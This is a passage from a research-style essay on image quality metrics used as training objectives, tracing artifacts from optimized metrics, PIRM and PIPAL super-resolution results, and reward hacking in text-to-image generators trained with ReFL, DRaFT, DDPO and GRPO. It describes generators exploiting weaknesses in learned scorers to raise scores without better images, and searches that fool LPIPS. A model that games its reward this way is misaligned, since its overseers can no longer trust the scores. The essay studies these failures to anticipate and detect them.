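VSI, which gives more weight to the parts of a picture that attract attention, has the highest correlation with human ratings on TID2013 but almost no correlation with the viewers' ranking of the networks. It is also one of the worst training objectives. LPIPS is close to the bottom on TID2013 but does well on all four tasks.

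Each of these correlations compares only 11 networks, so a value below about 0.62 could easily be chance. Almost every metric also ranks the network trained on it first. If viewers rank that network last, the difference of 10 ranks alone lowers the correlation by 0.45, however the metric ranks the other ten. Part of the gap between VSI's and LPIPS's correlations therefore repeats what viewers' votes had already shown about the two networks' pictures.

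The individual choices support the same conclusion, though. GMSD matched viewers' choices only 42% of the time for denoising and 45% to 47% of the time for deblurring and super-resolution, which is worse than chance. LPIPS matched them 66% of the time for denoising and 77% to 83% of the time for the other three tasks.

Ding and colleagues left PieAPP, a network trained on people's choices between distorted images, out of the training study because it does not preserve enough information about the image. But when they used it only to score the finished pictures, it agreed with viewers on 73% to 82% of choices in tasks other than denoising, almost as often as LPIPS. No network in the study had trained on PieAPP, so none had learned to exploit it. Ding and colleagues conclude that metrics like this can still monitor quality or help choose settings if the range of possible images is limited and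 well controlled.

### Where each artifact came from

The networks made different mistakes depending on the metric, and Ding and colleagues could usually trace a mistake to something in the metric's design.

Blur came mostly from MAE, NLPD and MS-SSIM. A blurred photograph often doesn't contain enough information to show exactly where an edge was. Suppose a pixel near the edge was equally likely to have been 0 or 200. Guessing either value gives an expected squared error of 20,000, while guessing 100 gives 10,000. The grey value minimises the expected error even though it is certainly wrong, and an image full of such guesses looks soft. Minimising MAE leads to the median rather than the mean, but it also tends to smooth the image. Smoothing helps remove noise, which would explain why MAE and MS-SSIM did best at denoising.

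Networks trained on FSIM, VSI and GMSD produced ringing, or faint ripples beside edges. All three metrics rely heavily on the strength of local edges and give little or no weight to other image properties. The networks found patterns that had about the right edge strength but looked nothing like the original. GMSD also discards brightness, which is probably why some of the images optimized for it came out too dark.

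Networks trained on MAD (most apparent distortion) produced images with white dots. For badly damaged images, MAD compares summary statistics of the responses to a bank of filters. Those statistics are too simple to determine the structure of a natural image, so an image can match them and still have the dots.

Excess contrast came from VIF, as one would expect from the gain term that lets a contrast-boosted copy score above a perfect one. Ding and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in the gain's denominator, which depends only on the reference. SSIM's formula uses the variance of both images, and a contrast boost of 1.5 gives

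2 × 1.5 / (1 + 1.5²) = 0.92

so the extra contrast lowers the score. The networks in this study had no interest in winning a codec comparison, but they arrived at the same trick as the people who sharpened video to raise VMAF.

Networks trained to optimize LPIPS or DISTS were good at producing plausible texture, but when denoising images they sometimes left noise in smooth areas, as if it were texture.

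Some of these distortions don't appear in the standard test collections. Ding and colleagues caution that the exact artifacts also depend on the network, its starting point and the training method.

Dobre-Baron, Savu-Jivanov and Ancuți (2025) are more optimistic. In *Evaluating Image Quality Metrics as Loss Functions for Image Dehazing*, they conclude that a sufficiently complex network largely avoids the problem. They trained two networks to remove haze from photographs, using 17 objectives. The small network gave some strange results, but the large one showed almost no artifacts, even with metrics that had failed in the earlier study.

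The paper's evidence is thin. It used no human viewers and scored the results with PSNR and SSIM. On the indoor photographs, the choice of objective barely affected the large network's PSNR, which stayed between 15.9 and 16.2 dB. The paper also lists the LPIPS, DISTS and PieAPP objectives with a minus sign, although lower is better for all three. Unless that is a misprint, training pushed those networks' outputs away from the clean photographs. PieAPP was the only objective that visibly distorted colours in the large network's output, yet it also had the best PSNR on outdoor photographs, by almost 2 dB.

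### Does a more accurate metric make a better objective?

Ding and colleagues compared metrics that differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy itself matters. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later super-resolution study, isolates the effect of accuracy better. It kept the DISTS formula and swapped the network that supplies its features. One version used VGG-16, the usual recognition network, and another used an untrained VGG-16 with random weights.

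The random version came last at predicting human ratings on every test collection. As a training objective, though, it beat two versions that used trained networks. Models trained with it produced pictures that averaged 58.0 on a combined quality score, against 59.4 for ordinary VGG-16, 54.4 for ResNet-50 and 42.0 for CLIP, the network behind many image reward models. Training on pixel error alone gave 52.0, so training with CLIP features produced worse pictures than using no learned metric.

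Zhang and colleagues had no human viewers either. Their quality score averages four no-reference metrics, whose results sometimes differed sharply. When the researchers combined pixel error with the CLIP features, one metric, LIQE, ranked the resulting pictures first among the six versions, while two of the other three ranked them last. LIQE is built on CLIP, so it may share the weaknesses that the training exploited. If so, the true result for CLIP is even worse than the average suggests.

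Adding an adversarial loss made the six versions' scores more similar. With this loss, a second network learns to tell the outputs from real photographs, and the first network trains to fool it. The standard deviation of the versions' average scores fell from 5.9 to 2.3, and all the versions with trained features scored between 61.6 and 62.1. Zhang and colleagues also saw fewer of the checkerboard patterns that VGG-16 features had produced. The choice of metric seems to matter much less once something else keeps the pictures close to real photographs.

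### Blind spots in learned metrics

LPIPS did well in the training study, but it is not hard to fool. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) searched for its mistakes and found images that look completely different from a photograph but have a very small LPIPS distance from it. They also found images that look almost identical to a photograph but have a distance from it about three times the average between two unrelated pictures.

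The cause is that LPIPS is far more sensitive to some pixel changes than to others. For changes of equal size, the LPIPS distance grows roughly 112 million times as much in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one. In some directions, LPIPS gives different images nearly the same features, whereas the toy metric gave them identical features.

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and rescaling to both images before comparing them, and averages the results over many random choices. An image that fools the metric under one transformation is unlikely to fool it under all of them. E-LPIPS also includes the raw pixels as a feature. When the researchers searched for different-looking images with a small distance, the ones they found for E-LPIPS were about five times closer to the original than those for LPIPS. The added robustness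 did not reduce accuracy, since E-LPIPS agreed with human choices 69.2% of the time, between the scores of two versions of LPIPS.

Later tests found the same problem in other metrics. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) started with cases where every viewer had agreed on which of two images was closer to a reference, then looked for imperceptible changes that would reverse a metric's ranking. They succeeded against every metric they tried, traditional and learned, and changes designed to fool LPIPS often fooled other metrics too. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes a version of LPIPS trained on images with such changes, whose scores no longer shifted much in response to changes that had fooled the original.

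These results are weaker evidence about training than they might seem. Ghildyal and Liu made the metric give good images bad scores, and most of the tests of R-LPIPS did the same. Training doesn't push a network toward such images, because they raise its error. The dangerous mistake is giving a bad image a good score, and the first of Kettunen and colleagues' two searches is direct evidence that LPIPS does this.

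Even so, ordinary training seems to run into these blind spots only occasionally. When Kettunen and colleagues trained networks for denoising and super-resolution, E-LPIPS gave consistently but only slightly better results than LPIPS. It also never produced the strange results that LPIPS sometimes led to with certain network designs. A restoration network starts from a damaged copy of the right picture, which probably keeps it away from the most bizarre images that score well on LPIPS.

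### Compression contests

The Challenge on Learned Image Compression (CLIC) gives an independent view, because its codecs come from competing teams and people judge the results. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues, 2020) compared several metrics with the human ranking of the 2020 entries. Higher is better for PSNR and MS-SSIM, so their ideal correlation with the human ranking is 1. PSNR had −0.14 and MS-SSIM 0.21. LPIPS and PIM, which the paper introduces, are distances, so their ideal is −1. LPIPS reached −0.85 and PIM −0.86.

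PIM learned from pairs of neighbouring video frames without any human ratings. Its success, like that of the random VGG-16, suggests that a metric can be useful without being fitted closely to people's opinions. PSNR may have failed even if the teams had not gamed it, because it was already a weak predictor of perceived quality across varied kinds of damage, and neural codecs produce many kinds.

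Codec developers have since given human judgment more weight than PSNR. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) presents a codec called PICO and evaluates it with 74,925 comparisons by 610 people, following CLIC's method. The paper reports PSNR only in an appendix, on the grounds that it reflects perceived quality poorly. The codec in *VLIC* (2025) generally did better than HiFiC and HFD, two earlier codecs, on measures that track human opinion, and worse on PSNR.

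Metrics made for these contests are still imperfect. The best entry in CLIC's 2024 track for video quality metrics reached a rank correlation of 0.825 with human judgments, according to *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in the creative industries. That figure measures how well the metric ranked finished videos and, as VSI's results show, does not predict how a codec trained on the metric would behave.

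LPIPS's good record may not last either. That record comes from the restoration networks and codecs of around 2020. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) reports that LPIPS now ranks pictures restored by adversarially trained networks above those from diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many steps, even though people prefer the diffusion models' richer and more coherent detail.

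## Why did a score that matched human opinion stop matching it?

The history of super-resolution shows how a score can become less useful when researchers compete on it. Researchers competed on PSNR until about 2017, when networks with a much worse PSNR began to produce better-looking pictures. They then adopted a no-reference score that agreed well with human raters. Two years later, a much larger study found that the score and human raters barely agreed on images from the newest kind of network. The two scores failed for different reasons, and the second failure is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers.

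### Competing on PSNR

For several years, a higher PSNR went with a better picture. *PIPAL* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve methods published between 2013 and 2019. A+, from 2014, averaged 23.82 dB, and EDSR, a deep network from 2017, reached 25.17 dB. People also preferred EDSR. Its human opinion score was 93 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

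But training for PSNR leads to blur, for the same reason that it softens uncertain edges in deblurring. When a network enlarges an image four times in each direction, it must turn each pixel into sixteen, and many different patterns would fit. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 100, always guessing 50 gives an expected squared error of 2,500, while picking 0 or 100 at random gives 5,000, so the grey guess is 3 dB better on PSNR.

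SRGAN, also from 2017, lacked this advantage. It was a generative adversarial network (GAN), so its training objective included an adversarial loss. Its PSNR was 2.6 dB lower than EDSR's, but its human opinion score was 47 points higher, enough to win about 57% of comparisons with EDSR.

### Accuracy against realism

One could respond by looking for a full-reference metric that matches human judgment better than PSNR does. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that no such metric can fully solve the problem. They distinguish distortion, which is how far a restored image is from its original, from perceptual quality, which is how much it looks like a real photograph of anything. Let X be the original image and R the restored one. Then the best perceptual quality available at a given level of distortion D is

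P(D) = min d(p_X, p_R), subject to E[Δ(X, R)] ≤ D

Here Δ is any full-reference distortion measure, and E is its average over images. The symbols p_X and p_R are the distributions of real and restored images, and d is a distance between them, so lower is better. The minimum runs over every method that sees only the damaged image.

Blau and Michaeli show that, for any distortion measure, P(D) never rises as D increases. A method on this curve can't become more accurate without becoming easier to tell from real photographs, except where the curve is flat.

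The grey pixel is an extreme case. A judge who knows that real pixels are 0 or 100 can spot a 50 every time. Random guesses of 0 and 100 have the same distribution as real pixels, so the judge can do no better than chance, but the squared error doubles. Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest achievable squared error, an increase of 3 dB. They point out that the most realistic super-resolution methods of the time had increased the error by nearly that much.

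Most of the realism costs less. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) quotes a 2021 result for squared error,

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

for P up to P*. D* is the lowest possible error, and P* is the distance from real images at that error. The distance here is the Wasserstein-2 distance, roughly how far values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Always guessing 50 gives D* = 2,500 and P* = 50, since each guess is 50 away from a real value. Guessing 25 or 75 at random halves the distance to 25 and raises the error to 2,500 + 25² = 3,125. So the first half of the improvement in realism takes only a quarter of the extra error.

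Choosing the most probable original image avoids averaging, but it can also produce unrealistic results. Blau and Michaeli tried this on a set of noisy images, most of them handwritten digits and a few of them blank. As they added noise, the method returned more and more blanks, because a blank was the most probable original. Each blank was realistic on its own, but the results contained far too many of them.

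The tradeoff also explains why PSNR had worked earlier. Only methods already near the curve have to trade accuracy for realism, and a poor method can improve in both. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods and found that accuracy and realism could improve together among the weaker ones, but among the best, one improved as the other got worse. EDSR was more accurate and more realistic than A+, whereas SRGAN was more realistic than EDSR but less accurate.

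This theorem covers only full-reference metrics. A no-reference metric is designed to measure realism directly, and the theorem gives no reason to expect its scores to differ from human opinion.

### The 2018 PIRM challenge

The PIRM challenge on super-resolution put this idea into practice. Its organisers describe it in Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018), *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution*. Twenty-one teams enlarged 100 test images by a factor of four, and the organisers ranked the entries by a perceptual index that combined two no-reference metrics:

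perceptual index = ½ × ((10 − Ma) + NIQE)

NIQE measures how far an image's statistics are from those of natural photographs, so lower is better. Ma is a learned metric made for super-resolution, and higher is better. An image with a Ma score of 8 and a NIQE score of 4 has an index of ½ × (2 + 4) = 3.

A team could have scored very well on the index by submitting attractive photographs of a different subject. The organisers therefore limited the root mean squared error (RMSE), measured in brightness levels out of 255, and ran a separate contest at each of three limits.

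| Region | RMSE limit | Same limit as PSNR | Winner's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 26.9 dB | 2.709 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 26.2 dB | 2.199 |
| 3 | 16 | 24.0 dB | 1.978 |

The results fit the theory well. In Region 1, entrants gained some realism with little added error, improving the index by 45% over EDSR while raising the error by 7%. In Region 3, one entry reached an index of 2.040 with an error of 13.17, but the winner needed an error of 15.30 to reach 1.978.

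To check the index, the organisers showed 35 people the outputs of the top ten entries and two older methods, on 20 images each. Raters marked every picture on a four-point scale from "definitely fake" to "definitely real". They didn't see the originals, so they judged only realism. Across the ten entries, the average index and the average rating had a rank correlation of 0.83, counting a lower index as better. The correlation was 0.76 for NIQE alone and 0.61 for Ma alone. RMSE and SSIM ranked the entries in roughly the reverse order of the ratings.

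A correlation of 0.83 was good support for the index, but most of it could have come from the differences between regions. Blau and colleagues report that the index did not always match the raters' order within a region. A made-up example shows how little this has to affect the overall figure. Take nine entries in three groups of three. Suppose that a score puts the groups in the right order but reverses the order inside every group. The squared rank differences are 4, 0 and 4 in each group, for a total of 24, so the rank correlation is

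1 − 6 × 24 / (9 × 80) = 0.80

Such a score would get every comparison inside a group wrong. Those comparisons decided the contest, since teams competed within a region and were often separated by a few hundredths of a point. The top five entries in Region 3 all had an index between 1.97 and 2.05.

### Training on the index

ESRGAN, an improved version of SRGAN, won Region 3. A year later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) cited the 0.83 correlation in *RankSRGAN* as a reason to train directly on scores of this kind. NIQE and the index include hand-made calculations that ordinary network training can't use directly, so the researchers trained a network called the Ranker to imitate them. They enlarged photographs with three existing methods, scored patches of the results with NIQE, and taught the Ranker to put the patches in the same order. The Ranker's order had a rank correlation of 0.88 with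 NIQE's. They then added the Ranker's score to SRGAN's usual training objectives.

This worked, though the gain over ESRGAN was slight. On the PIRM test images, RankSRGAN had an index of 1.95, against 1.98 for ESRGAN and 2.09 for SRGAN. Its PSNR was at least as high as theirs. In the developers' own test, 30 people picked the more natural and realistic of two pictures and tended to prefer RankSRGAN to ESRGAN.

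The longer version of the paper, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), *RankSRGAN*, already contained a warning sign. It reports NIQE scores for real photographs and for the networks' reconstructions of them, with lower scores meant to indicate more natural images. The photographs averaged 4.90, SRGAN 4.12, ESRGAN 3.81 and RankSRGAN 3.74. RankSRGAN's picture scored better than the real photograph 90% of the time. A sharpened video that scores higher on VMAF than its untouched original is the same kind of warning sign.

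Training on NIQE can't be the main cause, because SRGAN had not trained on it and still scored better than the photographs 76% of the time. A more likely cause is that NIQE measures distance from typical statistics, and few real photographs are typical. Suppose a texture measurement averages 10 in real photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. Real photographs are then about 1.6 away from 10 on average, while a network that always produces exactly 10 has a distance of zero and scores as more natural than nearly every photograph. The longer paper acknowledges that a better index does not always mean better visual quality.

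### A million comparisons

PIPAL tested the index on a much larger scale. Gu and colleagues took 250 small patches of photographs and made 116 damaged or restored versions of each, including the outputs of many GANs. More than 500 people made 1.13 million judgments, each time looking at an original patch with two versions of it and picking the one closer to the original.

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings. If two images have scores A and B, then

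probability that a rater picks the first = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Every image starts at 1,400 points. After each choice, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the win was unexpected.

The table gives the rank correlation between several metrics and these scores, image by image, for two kinds of super-resolution network.

| Metric | Networks trained for PSNR | GANs |
|---|---|---|
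| PSNR | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| LPIPS (VGG version) | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| DISTS | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PieAPP | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| NIQE | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Ma | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Perceptual index | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Every metric did worse on GAN images, but the index and Ma lost almost all their agreement with human opinion. Gu and colleagues suggest that older metrics measure departures from the simple statistics of natural images. Blur and noise cause such departures, but a GAN can match those statistics and still get details wrong. For example, it might draw convincing feathers that run in a different direction from those in the original.

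The scores for individual methods show what this meant for the competition.

| Method | Year | PSNR (dB) | Perceptual index | Human opinion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 2017 | 25.17 | 5.35 | 1,447 |
| RCAN | 2018 | 25.21 | 5.24 | 1,455 |
| SRGAN | 2017 | 22.57 | 2.77 | 1,494 |
| ESRGAN | 2018 | 22.51 | 3.22 | 1,534 |
| RankSRGAN | 2019 | 22.11 | 2.56 | 1,518 |

RankSRGAN has the best index of the twelve methods, but ESRGAN has the best human score. Gu and colleagues conclude that work on the index stopped improving pictures after ESRGAN, and that optimizing too hard for one metric may make them worse. The first conclusion is fair, but this pair of networks is weak evidence for the second, because their 16-point gap in human score means that people would pick ESRGAN about 52% of the time. ESRGAN's higher score also conflicts with the RankSRGAN developers' own test, perhaps because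 that test asked which picture looked more realistic and PIPAL asked which was closer to the original.

PIPAL's text and table disagree about whether people preferred RCAN or EDSR. RCAN had the higher PSNR, but the text states that its human score was lower than EDSR's, which would make it a second example of a higher PSNR that didn't bring a higher human score. The table lists RCAN's human score as about 8 points higher. If the table is right, people slightly preferred the network with the higher PSNR, and this is not a second example.

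### Why 0.83 and 0.02 are not comparable

The index's correlations with human opinion, 0.83 in 2018 and 0.02 in 2020, are not directly comparable. The first was calculated from the averages of ten entries, using raters who judged whether pictures looked real, and the second from individual images, using raters who judged similarity to an original that the index never receives. Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration*, a longer version of the PIPAL study, acknowledge that it is unfair to compare no-reference metrics directly with full-reference ones on this task.

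PIPAL's published averages let us remove one of these differences. Across the twelve methods in the original comparison, the average index and the average human score have a rank correlation of about 0.83, the same as in the PIRM challenge. The longer paper also lists 13 variants of GAN-based methods, and across those the correlation is 0.58. ESRGAN has the best human score of the 13 but only the eleventh-best index. Without it, the correlation is 0.86, so the index could still sort the other methods into better and worse.

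Averaging can't be the whole explanation. The PIRM organisers also checked 480 individual outputs, after subtracting each image's average score to remove differences between scenes, and the index was still among the metrics that agreed best with raters. The change in the question raters were asked probably matters too. Invented texture can look entirely real and still be wrong, and a metric that doesn't use the original image can't detect the error. Of the index's two parts, NIQE was the better one in the PIRM challenge, but Ma was far better on PIPAL's PSNR-trained networks.

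The safest comparison is between the two columns of PIPAL's results, 0.57 and 0.02, because the raters, the question and the calculation were the same. Some of the drop may be due to the narrower range of quality among the GAN images. Most of the GANs enlarged images by a factor of four, while the PSNR-trained networks used factors from two to eight. Images of similar quality are harder for any metric to rank, which may partly explain why all the metrics did worse on the GAN images. But PieAPP's correlation on those images was still 0.55, so the index must have had a problem of its own with GANs.

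### What random error can and can't do

Some loss of agreement is inevitable when people select by an imperfect score. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and its correlation with quality is 0.71, which would be respectable for a metric.

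If we keep the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, its score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55, because the largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51 and the score's standard deviation is 1.41. Quality and error contribute equally to the score's variance, so on average each also contributes half of the winner's score, or about 1.77. Choosing by true quality would have given an average quality of 2.51.

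So random error inflates the apparent gain, but it doesn't make quality fall. Quality keeps rising as selection continues, at half the rate of the score. With 10,000 candidates, the winning candidate's score averages 5.45 and its quality averages 2.72.

The correlation between score and quality also falls from 0.71 among all candidates to about 0.38 in the top tenth by score, even though nobody has gamed the metric or changed it. The scores in that group are close together, so errors make up more of the difference between them. This may partly explain why the index could separate the PIRM regions but worked less well within them.

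Quality can fall as the score rises only if the search can drive up the score's error, which is the score minus the quality. Suppose a network learns to add a fake texture, and each unit of texture raises the error by 1 and lowers quality by 0.4. The score then rises by 0.6 per unit, so after ten units it is 6 points higher and quality is 4 points lower. Training can produce such a picture, but choosing among ordinary candidates would rarely find one.

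RankSRGAN did train on an imitation of NIQE and could have gone this way, but it doesn't seem to have gone far. Its human score in PIPAL is 24 points higher than SRGAN's, the network it was built on, so training on the score may well have helped a little. RankSRGAN also kept SRGAN's other objectives, including the adversarial one, which would have penalised pictures that looked too unlike photographs.

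Gu and colleagues got a much worse result when they removed those restraints. They started from an ESRGAN output and changed its pixels directly to improve one metric at a time, without letting PSNR fall. Even optimizing for LPIPS and DISTS, which had done comparatively well on GANs, produced pictures with serious artifacts.

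## What does this history lead one to expect when a generator is trained on a score?

To train a text-to-image generator on a score, developers repeatedly generate images, score them with a reward model, and adjust the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. Some methods calculate how the score would change with each pixel, while others use only the score.

### Backpropagating through the scorer

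Most generators start from random noise and remove it over several dozen steps, using the same network each time. Nobody can calculate how a slight change to a pixel would change a person's opinion of the result. But a program can calculate how it would change the score from a neural network that imitates people's opinions, as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out. Backpropagation carries this calculation from the score to the pixels, and from there to the generator's weights.

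Suppose the score rises by 0.3 for each unit of brightness, and raising one of the generator's weights by 1 makes the picture 2 units brighter. The score then rises by 0.6 per unit of that weight, so training increases the weight whether or not the extra brightness improves the picture.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced a method of this kind called ReFL, along with the ImageReward scorer. With a 40-step generator, it works as follows:

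1. Train briefly on ordinary pictures and captions, using the generator's original objective. This helps to prevent rapid overfitting to the scorer.
2. Start a new picture and run the generator to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40.
3. Predict the finished picture from there in one jump, and score it.
4. Backpropagate the score through that last step only, and update the weights.

Xu and colleagues start at step 30 because ImageReward's scores did not reliably separate good pictures from bad ones before then. Up to step 15, every predicted picture scored low.

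*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which scores the finished picture instead. The first version backpropagated through all 50 sampling steps, but the gradients grew too large. Backpropagating through only the last step gave the best reward for the computing time. Last-step training had been unstable in the ReFL experiments, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the set-up. Training through one step still changes the whole process, because the same network runs at every step.

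Ding and colleagues trained their restoration networks in the same way, with a full-reference metric in place of the reward model.

### Using only the score

Some scores have no useful gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, reward a generator for drawing the right number of objects with

reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

A picture with three giraffes instead of four gets a reward of 0.75. The reward jumps when a giraffe appears or disappears, and small changes to pixels otherwise don't affect it. Policy-gradient methods can handle such a reward because they need only its value.

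Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, presented one called DDPO. At each step, the generator predicts an average next image and adds random noise, so a program can calculate how probable the resulting image was. In its simplest form, DDPO changes the weights in the direction

sum over steps of (gradient of the step's log probability × final score)

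In one paper, training a generator on a score made the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. One of the paper's rewards used LLaVA, an early vision-language model, to describe each picture, and then measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

DDPO, a policy gradient method, needs many more samples than DRaFT, which backpropagates through the scorer and raised aesthetic scores over 200 times faster. A policy gradient also has difficulty with images the generator never produces. Black and colleagues' generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike" before training, and they attribute its later progress to what it learned from other prompts. Backpropagation can push the generator towards images it has never made, so one would expect it to find a scorer's weaknesses sooner.

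Many newer generators use flow matching, which follows a fixed path from noise to image, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. Flow-GRPO adds randomness at each step and adjusts the path to compensate, which leaves the distribution of images unchanged. The generator can then produce alternatives whose probabilities can be calculated. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

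### The GRPO advantage

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, generates a group of G images for one prompt and compares their scores. The advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ to R_G) / standard deviation of R₁ to R_G

where R is the score. Suppose four images score 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps behind the first two images less probable and the steps behind the last two more probable. Every step of an image gets the same advantage, because the score arrives only at the end. GRPO also limits how much an update can gain from changing a step's probability, which keeps single updates small.

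If the scores are instead 4.97, 4.99, 5.01 and 5.03, the standard deviation is 0.0224. The advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so a trivial difference in scores has the same effect on training as a large one.

When a scorer gives similar images nearly equal scores, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the scorer's errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. Random errors should partly cancel over many groups, but a small, consistent preference for one kind of picture adds up.

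This explanation is incomplete, because the paper's remedy doesn't remove the magnification. The remedy replaces each image's score with the share of the other images it beats. For the four images above, the shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising them gives the same four advantages as normalising the original scores. The remedy may still help for another reason, such as limiting the influence of one unusually high score.

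### What differs from the older cases

A score should be easier to hack when there is no original image to compare the output with. The PIRM organisers could limit how far an entry strayed from the original photograph, but a prompt is a weaker check.

A prompt also allows many good pictures, so the generator can change the style, viewpoint or lighting without making a mistake. This gives training more room for real improvement, but it also makes hacking easier to miss. When Black and colleagues rewarded animal pictures for matching their prompts, nearly all of them became more cartoon-like or artistic. The prompts didn't specify a style, so no single cartoon was wrong. The researchers suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that the generator had mostly seen animals doing the prompted activities in illustrations. Only the first explanation would be a weakness in the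 scorer.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that some prompts allowed higher scores than others. They argue that aiming for the same target on every prompt causes hacking. But the loss they criticise is a constant target minus the score, so changing the target doesn't change the gradient. The more likely problem is that training keeps pushing the score up even when an image is already as good as its prompt allows. An image of a plain mug, for example, may only score higher if the mug is no longer plain. Similarly, Clark and colleagues found that their model sometimes drew detailed images for prompts that asked for a simpler style.

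Training changes the generator's weights, whereas the searches that fooled LPIPS changed the pixels of one picture. A change to the weights has to raise scores across many prompts, so the strangest tricks should be harder to learn. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures of other animals that an image classifier would label as cats. A direct search over pixels can often fool a classifier with invisible noise, but the generator gave the animals visible cat-like textures and mostly kept their shapes. But any trick a generator does learn can spread beyond the training prompts. One model learned a style from 45 animal prompts, and the style also appeared in its pictures of other subjects.

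The pretrained generator's tendency to produce natural-looking images should also make hacking harder, at least at first. This tendency serves the same purpose as the adversarial loss in super-resolution, but it can fade during training, while the adversarial loss applies throughout. Developers can slow this fading by returning to ordinary pictures during training, as ReFL does, or by adding a KL penalty, which grows as the generator moves away from its starting version.

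Finally, the generator can lose variety. Suppose it can draw a castle by day, which scores 8.0, or by night, which scores 8.1. If it draws each half the time, the average score is 8.05, and if it always draws the night scene, the average is 8.1. Even this tiny difference rewards dropping the day scene entirely, and a metric that scores one image at a time can't detect the loss of variety.

When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore without a KL penalty, all four held-out quality scores rose, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. A generator has to produce varied outputs, whereas a sharpening filter or a restoration network does not. Hacking is therefore harder to detect than in the older cases if one checks only quality scores, but easier if one compares the outputs with each other.

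Overall, these differences should make exploits that rely on tiny pixel changes rarer and broad changes in style or variety more common. Whether hacking will be more frequent also depends on how long developers train the generator.

### Prediction 1: surplus score will come from whatever the scorer credits without limit

Researchers had already described failures of CLIP-based and aesthetic scorers by 2023, so those scorers can test the five predictions only in hindsight, when it would be easy to choose predictions that fit. Only the newest vision-language judges, whose weaknesses researchers are still discovering, can test the predictions before the results are known.

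The first prediction comes from VMAF, which rose with contrast because one of its components had no penalty for too much. The same thing should happen wherever real improvements run out before the score does. Suppose

score = min(detail, 5) + 0.5 × saturation

and viewers like more saturation only up to 3. Training can at first raise the score by improving both. Once detail reaches 5, only saturation can raise the score further, and it continues to do so after the pictures have started to look worse.

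Aesthetic scorers are obvious candidates for gaming. Black and colleagues describe theirs as a linear model on CLIP features, so each extra unit of a positively weighted feature raises the score by the same amount, until the feature can go no higher.

To test this prediction fairly, researchers should name the attribute before training. They could take ordinary pictures, increase one attribute at a time, and look for an attribute that keeps raising the score after people stop liking the increase. The prediction fails if long training leaves that attribute unchanged in the generator's pictures, or if the extra score comes mainly from attributes whose effect on the score had already levelled off.

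### Prediction 2: defects that all the scorers overlook will survive combining them

The Moscow group's filters raised VMAF while leaving SSIM almost unchanged, so requiring a good score on both would not have excluded them. Part of this prediction is arithmetic, since a defect that changes none of the scores doesn't change their sum. Whether the generator will keep producing the defect is uncertain.

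When scores are summed, a defect can survive even if one scorer penalises it. If extra gloss adds 1 point on one scorer and loses 0.4 on another, the sum still rises by 0.6. Many scorers are also built on CLIP, so they may miss the same defects. Clark and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score, all built on CLIP, and still had to scale the changes from training down to 75% afterwards to reduce overfitting to the rewards.

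The prediction would be wrong if training on a combination of scorers reliably removed a defect that appears when training on one scorer and that none of the combined scorers penalises. This could happen if the defect usually occurs alongside another defect that some scorer does penalise.

### Prediction 3: agreement with people on existing images will overstate reliability after training

In Ding and colleagues' study, the metric that best matched human ratings on a standard collection was one of the worst training objectives. Reward models have also matched human judgments well. Xu and colleagues report that ImageReward agreed with their annotators on 65.3% of image pairs, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. It also ranked six generators in the same order as the researchers did, while CLIP's ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with theirs. None of those generators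 had trained on ImageReward, so these results can't show how well it would judge one that had.

Ba and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy. They argue that scorers are easier to hack when they agree less with people, and they report the following accuracies on human preferences.

| Scorer | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% |
| HPS | 72.9% |
| ICT | 87.6% |
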